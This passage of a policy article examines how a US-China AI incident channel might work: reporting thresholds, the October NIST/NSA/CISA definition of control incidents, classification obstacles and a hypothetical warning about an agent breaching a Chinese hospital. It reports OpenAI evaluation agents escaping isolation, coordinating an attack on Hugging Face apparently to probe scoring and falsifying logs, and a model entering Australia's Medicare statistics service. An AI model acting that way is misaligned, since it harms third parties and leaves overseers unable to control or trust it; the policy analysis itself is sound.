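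Trump and Xi met again on November 19, for an hour, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that no written statement after the talks included that agreement. Public accounts of the meeting gave no further detail about the incident channel.

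The November round of the dialogue was to be a separate meeting of officials. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, gave the date as November 27. Neither government appears to have announced that the meeting took place, and if officials agreed on a threshold there, they have not made it public.

The two armed forces have gone much further with ships and aircraft. They have written rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and each year they review how well both sides have followed them. They held this year's meeting in Shanghai during the same week as the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and a separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington on November 2 and 3. Officials who received a warning about an AI agent would have no agreed rule to compare it with, as an American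 captain does when a Chinese ship complains.

### Which incidents would count?

Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that read a hospital's files without breaking anything would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, wanted both leaders to hear quickly about the gravest cases, such as interference with nuclear command systems.

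The American government has written a definition of an AI incident, though for companies rather than diplomats. On October 16 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or evaluating AI agents. According to National Law Review, an "SI control incident" happens when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If a criminal took over an agent by planting hidden instructions on a web page and the agent then broke into a system, the break-in would not be a control incident. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

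Distinguishing a fault in the model from misuse of it helps engineers, but it would be a poor test for deciding when to call Beijing. A Chinese hospital affected by the incident would face the same emergency in either case, and the developer might need days to find out which it was.

The definition also leaves out harm that people cause by believing a false answer. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, summarises a CNN report about a near-disaster in the spring, during the US-Iran conflict. An American military analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and its output wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off to support a boarding operation before a senior analyst rejected the finding. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. If the story is accurate, the mistake could easily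 have led to a military clash with China, even though no AI agent had acted without instructions. Only the Pentagon could have reported it, and the details of the operation were presumably classified.

The same commentary reports that the two governments disagree over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and that Beijing will not accept a threshold set by Washington alone. It also says China had not made clear who would answer the hotline. These are one writer's claims, but the dispute is plausible because a government that set the threshold by itself could demand reports from the other side while finding reasons to withhold its own.

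### From the developer to Washington

Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it has heard of. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The October practices are voluntary. Under the reporting stage, a developer should:

- notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target
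- make any reports the law requires, for example to CISA or the police
- after that, voluntarily send information about the incident or near-miss to CAISSI and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center
- share information publicly when and where this is required

The voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, which is also what a rival government would most want to know.

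The first report of an incident could bypass both governments. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital, the practices recommend that the developer tell the hospital and give its response team a timeline and transcripts. Chinese officials might therefore hear from the hospital before the American government had drafted a warning. The developer's message would reach the people who could disconnect the affected machine, but the company could not tell them whether an American spy agency was involved.

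If a company sends the same report to two agencies, the government holds two records, and one is easier to release than the other. CAISI's copy would ordinarily stay unclassified. The NSA's analysts would probably compare their copy with secret intelligence, such as intercepted messages showing that Chinese police had noticed the break-in, and their assessment would then be classified. If a diplomat drafted the warning from that assessment, officials would have to work out which sentences came from the company and which from the intercepts before releasing any of the warning.

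The President has also given the intelligence agencies a leading role in AI policy. In October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). It is unclear whether the Force will handle incident reports. If it did, disclosure would be faster, because the director can already settle disclosure disputes between intelligence agencies. But the Force's papers would probably start out as classified intelligence, and Beijing would receive safety warnings from the head of American intelligence.

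It would be simpler for CAISI to write the first warning from the company's report alone. The NSA could check the draft for anything harmful without adding its own material.

### How quickly did the facts emerge in 2026?

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents give some idea of how much officials would know at first. From July 11 to 13, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) give the sequence of events:

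- **July 16.** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **July 20.** OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.
- **August 26.** OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, published detailed reports.

METR, which tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. VOA adds that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

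The victim had announced the attack four days before the developer linked the attack to its own agents. On July 16 an American official could have told Beijing when the attack happened and whom it affected, but presumably not who was responsible. A detailed public explanation took another five weeks. If the victim had been a Chinese company, its government could have spent those first four days suspecting the NSA. The falsified logs are another reason for caution, since an early warning based on an agent's own records could be wrong.

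The second incident came to light more slowly. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, about three months later. It is unclear how much of that time passed before OpenAI noticed. The company has said it found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes.

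Secrecy rules do not seem to have caused either delay. Australia is a close American ally and the system held health statistics, yet its government waited far longer than a hotline would allow. Faster approval in Washington would do little for China if a developer took months to notice or report an intrusion. But once OpenAI understood the July attack, the company and outside investigators published a great deal about it, including how the agents had organised themselves, so an American official could give all of that to Beijing without asking permission.

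### A notice about a Chinese hospital

According to The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how the United States or China would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A hypothetical case shows how much of that assurance they could give under secrecy rules.

Suppose an American developer is training an unreleased agent. One night the agent leaves its test environment and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, where it copies staff passwords and overloads the appointments server. Nine hours later the developer's monitoring raises an alarm. Engineers stop the agent, and the company reports the incident to CAISSI. The hospital does not yet seem to have noticed the intrusion, and the White House wants to warn the Chinese government that day.

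| Field | Draft wording | Send at once | Needs approval | Probably withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | "From 01:20 to 10:35 Beijing time on March 4" | The whole entry | – | – |
| Systems affected | "The appointments server and some staff accounts at one hospital in Chengdu" | The whole entry, with the server's internet address | – | Anything American spies know about the network |
| Whether intended | "The developer says it did not direct this. The agent was not working for the US government." | The first sentence | The second sentence | Information about other American operations |
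| Model | "An unreleased AI agent from a US developer" | "An AI agent from a US developer" | The company's name and the fact that the model is unreleased | The model's detailed capabilities |
| Method of entry | "The agent used the remote-login service. Disconnect it." | The whole entry | A description of the flaw | Working attack code |
| How it was detected | "The developer's monitoring found it." | – | The whole entry | How the monitoring works |
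| Containment | "The developer stopped the agent at 10:35 and blocked its outside connections." | The whole entry | – | The design of the company's safeguards |

The entries are inferences from the general rules. The "send at once" column assumes that the company supplied the facts and agreed in advance to let officials repeat them. Without that agreement, lawyers would have to consider the Trade Secrets Act while the hospital's passwords were still in use. The company would give the approvals for its own secrets, and approvals for anything classified would go through the foreign-disclosure or declassification rules.

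The government's statement about intention would be the most valuable line in the notice and one of the hardest to clear. To make it honestly, an official would have to ask every agency that might use such an agent, including some whose operations the official is not normally allowed to know about. Those agencies might refuse to answer. And if the government regularly issued denials, leaving one out would look like a confession, as with reassuring test results. The draft reduces this problem by referring to only one agent, so it would still be true if American spies were in the same network for other reasons.

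How much Washington could reveal about the method would depend on the flaw. If the software's maker had already published a repair, the notice could name that repair. If the flaw were previously unknown, a full description could help Chinese hackers break into other hospitals that run the same software, including American ones. American intelligence agencies might also want to keep using the flaw. Washington could instead advise the hospital to disconnect the service, and could report the flaw separately to the software's maker. If the intrusion threatened patients' lives, the emergency disclosure rule would allow an agency head to reveal more.

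In this example the developer detected the agent, so the sixth field matters little. It would be a serious problem if the NSA had detected the agent first through its existing surveillance of the hospital's internet provider. The notice would then have to leave out how the agent was detected, and might have to wait until the company could confirm the facts from its own records.

### Would Beijing find the notice useful?

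With the information sent immediately, the hospital's technicians could disconnect the login service, change the passwords and search nine hours of records from the right server. They would not need the model's name or the attack code to do this. Their main unanswered question would be whether the agent had reached other hospitals, which the developer might not know either.

Chinese security officials would also want to know whether the break-in was an accident, and the notice would be less useful for that. They could compare the times and addresses with the hospital's records. A match would show that the sender knew what the agent had done, but a government that had ordered the break-in would know that too.

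The timing of the notice would be better evidence. A spy agency rarely gives up access that its target has not noticed, so a guilty government would be much less likely than an innocent one to send a warning before the hospital finds the intruder. The same warning would persuade far fewer people if it arrived a day after the hospital had gone public, because a guilty government would then also want to call the episode an accident. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, so a warning in that case would have arrived too late to be convincing.

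A hasty notice could also damage trust. Suppose Washington announced on the first day that the agent had acted by itself, and the developer discovered a week later that a criminal had hijacked it. Chinese officials would trust the next notice less. Washington could instead limit its first message to the times, the systems and the containment measures, and say that the cause was unknown. It could send a second message once the developer understood the cause and the right officials had approved the wording. Until then, Beijing would face some uncertainty, but it would at least know that the agent had stopped and whom to ask.

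The transcripts that the October practices recommend sharing with victims could help fill the gap. The developer could remove any working attack code and send the hospital a record of the agent's commands. Chinese technicians could compare the record line by line with their own logs, so it would be much harder to fake convincingly than a diplomatic note.

### What happens to the reply?

The developer's engineers would also need information from China, such as whether a second server had failed or whether the agent had left a program behind. Chinese law might prevent the hospital from sending its logs abroad without official approval. American officials could classify a confidential reply as foreign government information, and engineers without security clearances might then be unable to read it. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing that technical replies are not confidential unless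 the sender marks them confidential.

Chinese officials might also suspect that Washington wanted the logs for other purposes. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, said in July that dialogue on AI helps the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, according to Chow. Her argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how both sides protected sensitive information.

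If a Chinese AI agent got into an American hospital's computer systems, Chinese officials would have to fill in the same fields under rules that are largely hidden from outsiders. They might need permission to name the developer, or even to confirm that the agent was Chinese. The two governments could agree on a single form, and each could approve the "send at once" fields for release in advance under its own law. American agencies could do this through their classification guides and testing agreements.

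Officials could first try the form on a past incident. The experts who spoke to VOA thought exchanging information about recent incidents would be a realistic start for the dialogue, and the facts of the Hugging Face attack are already public.
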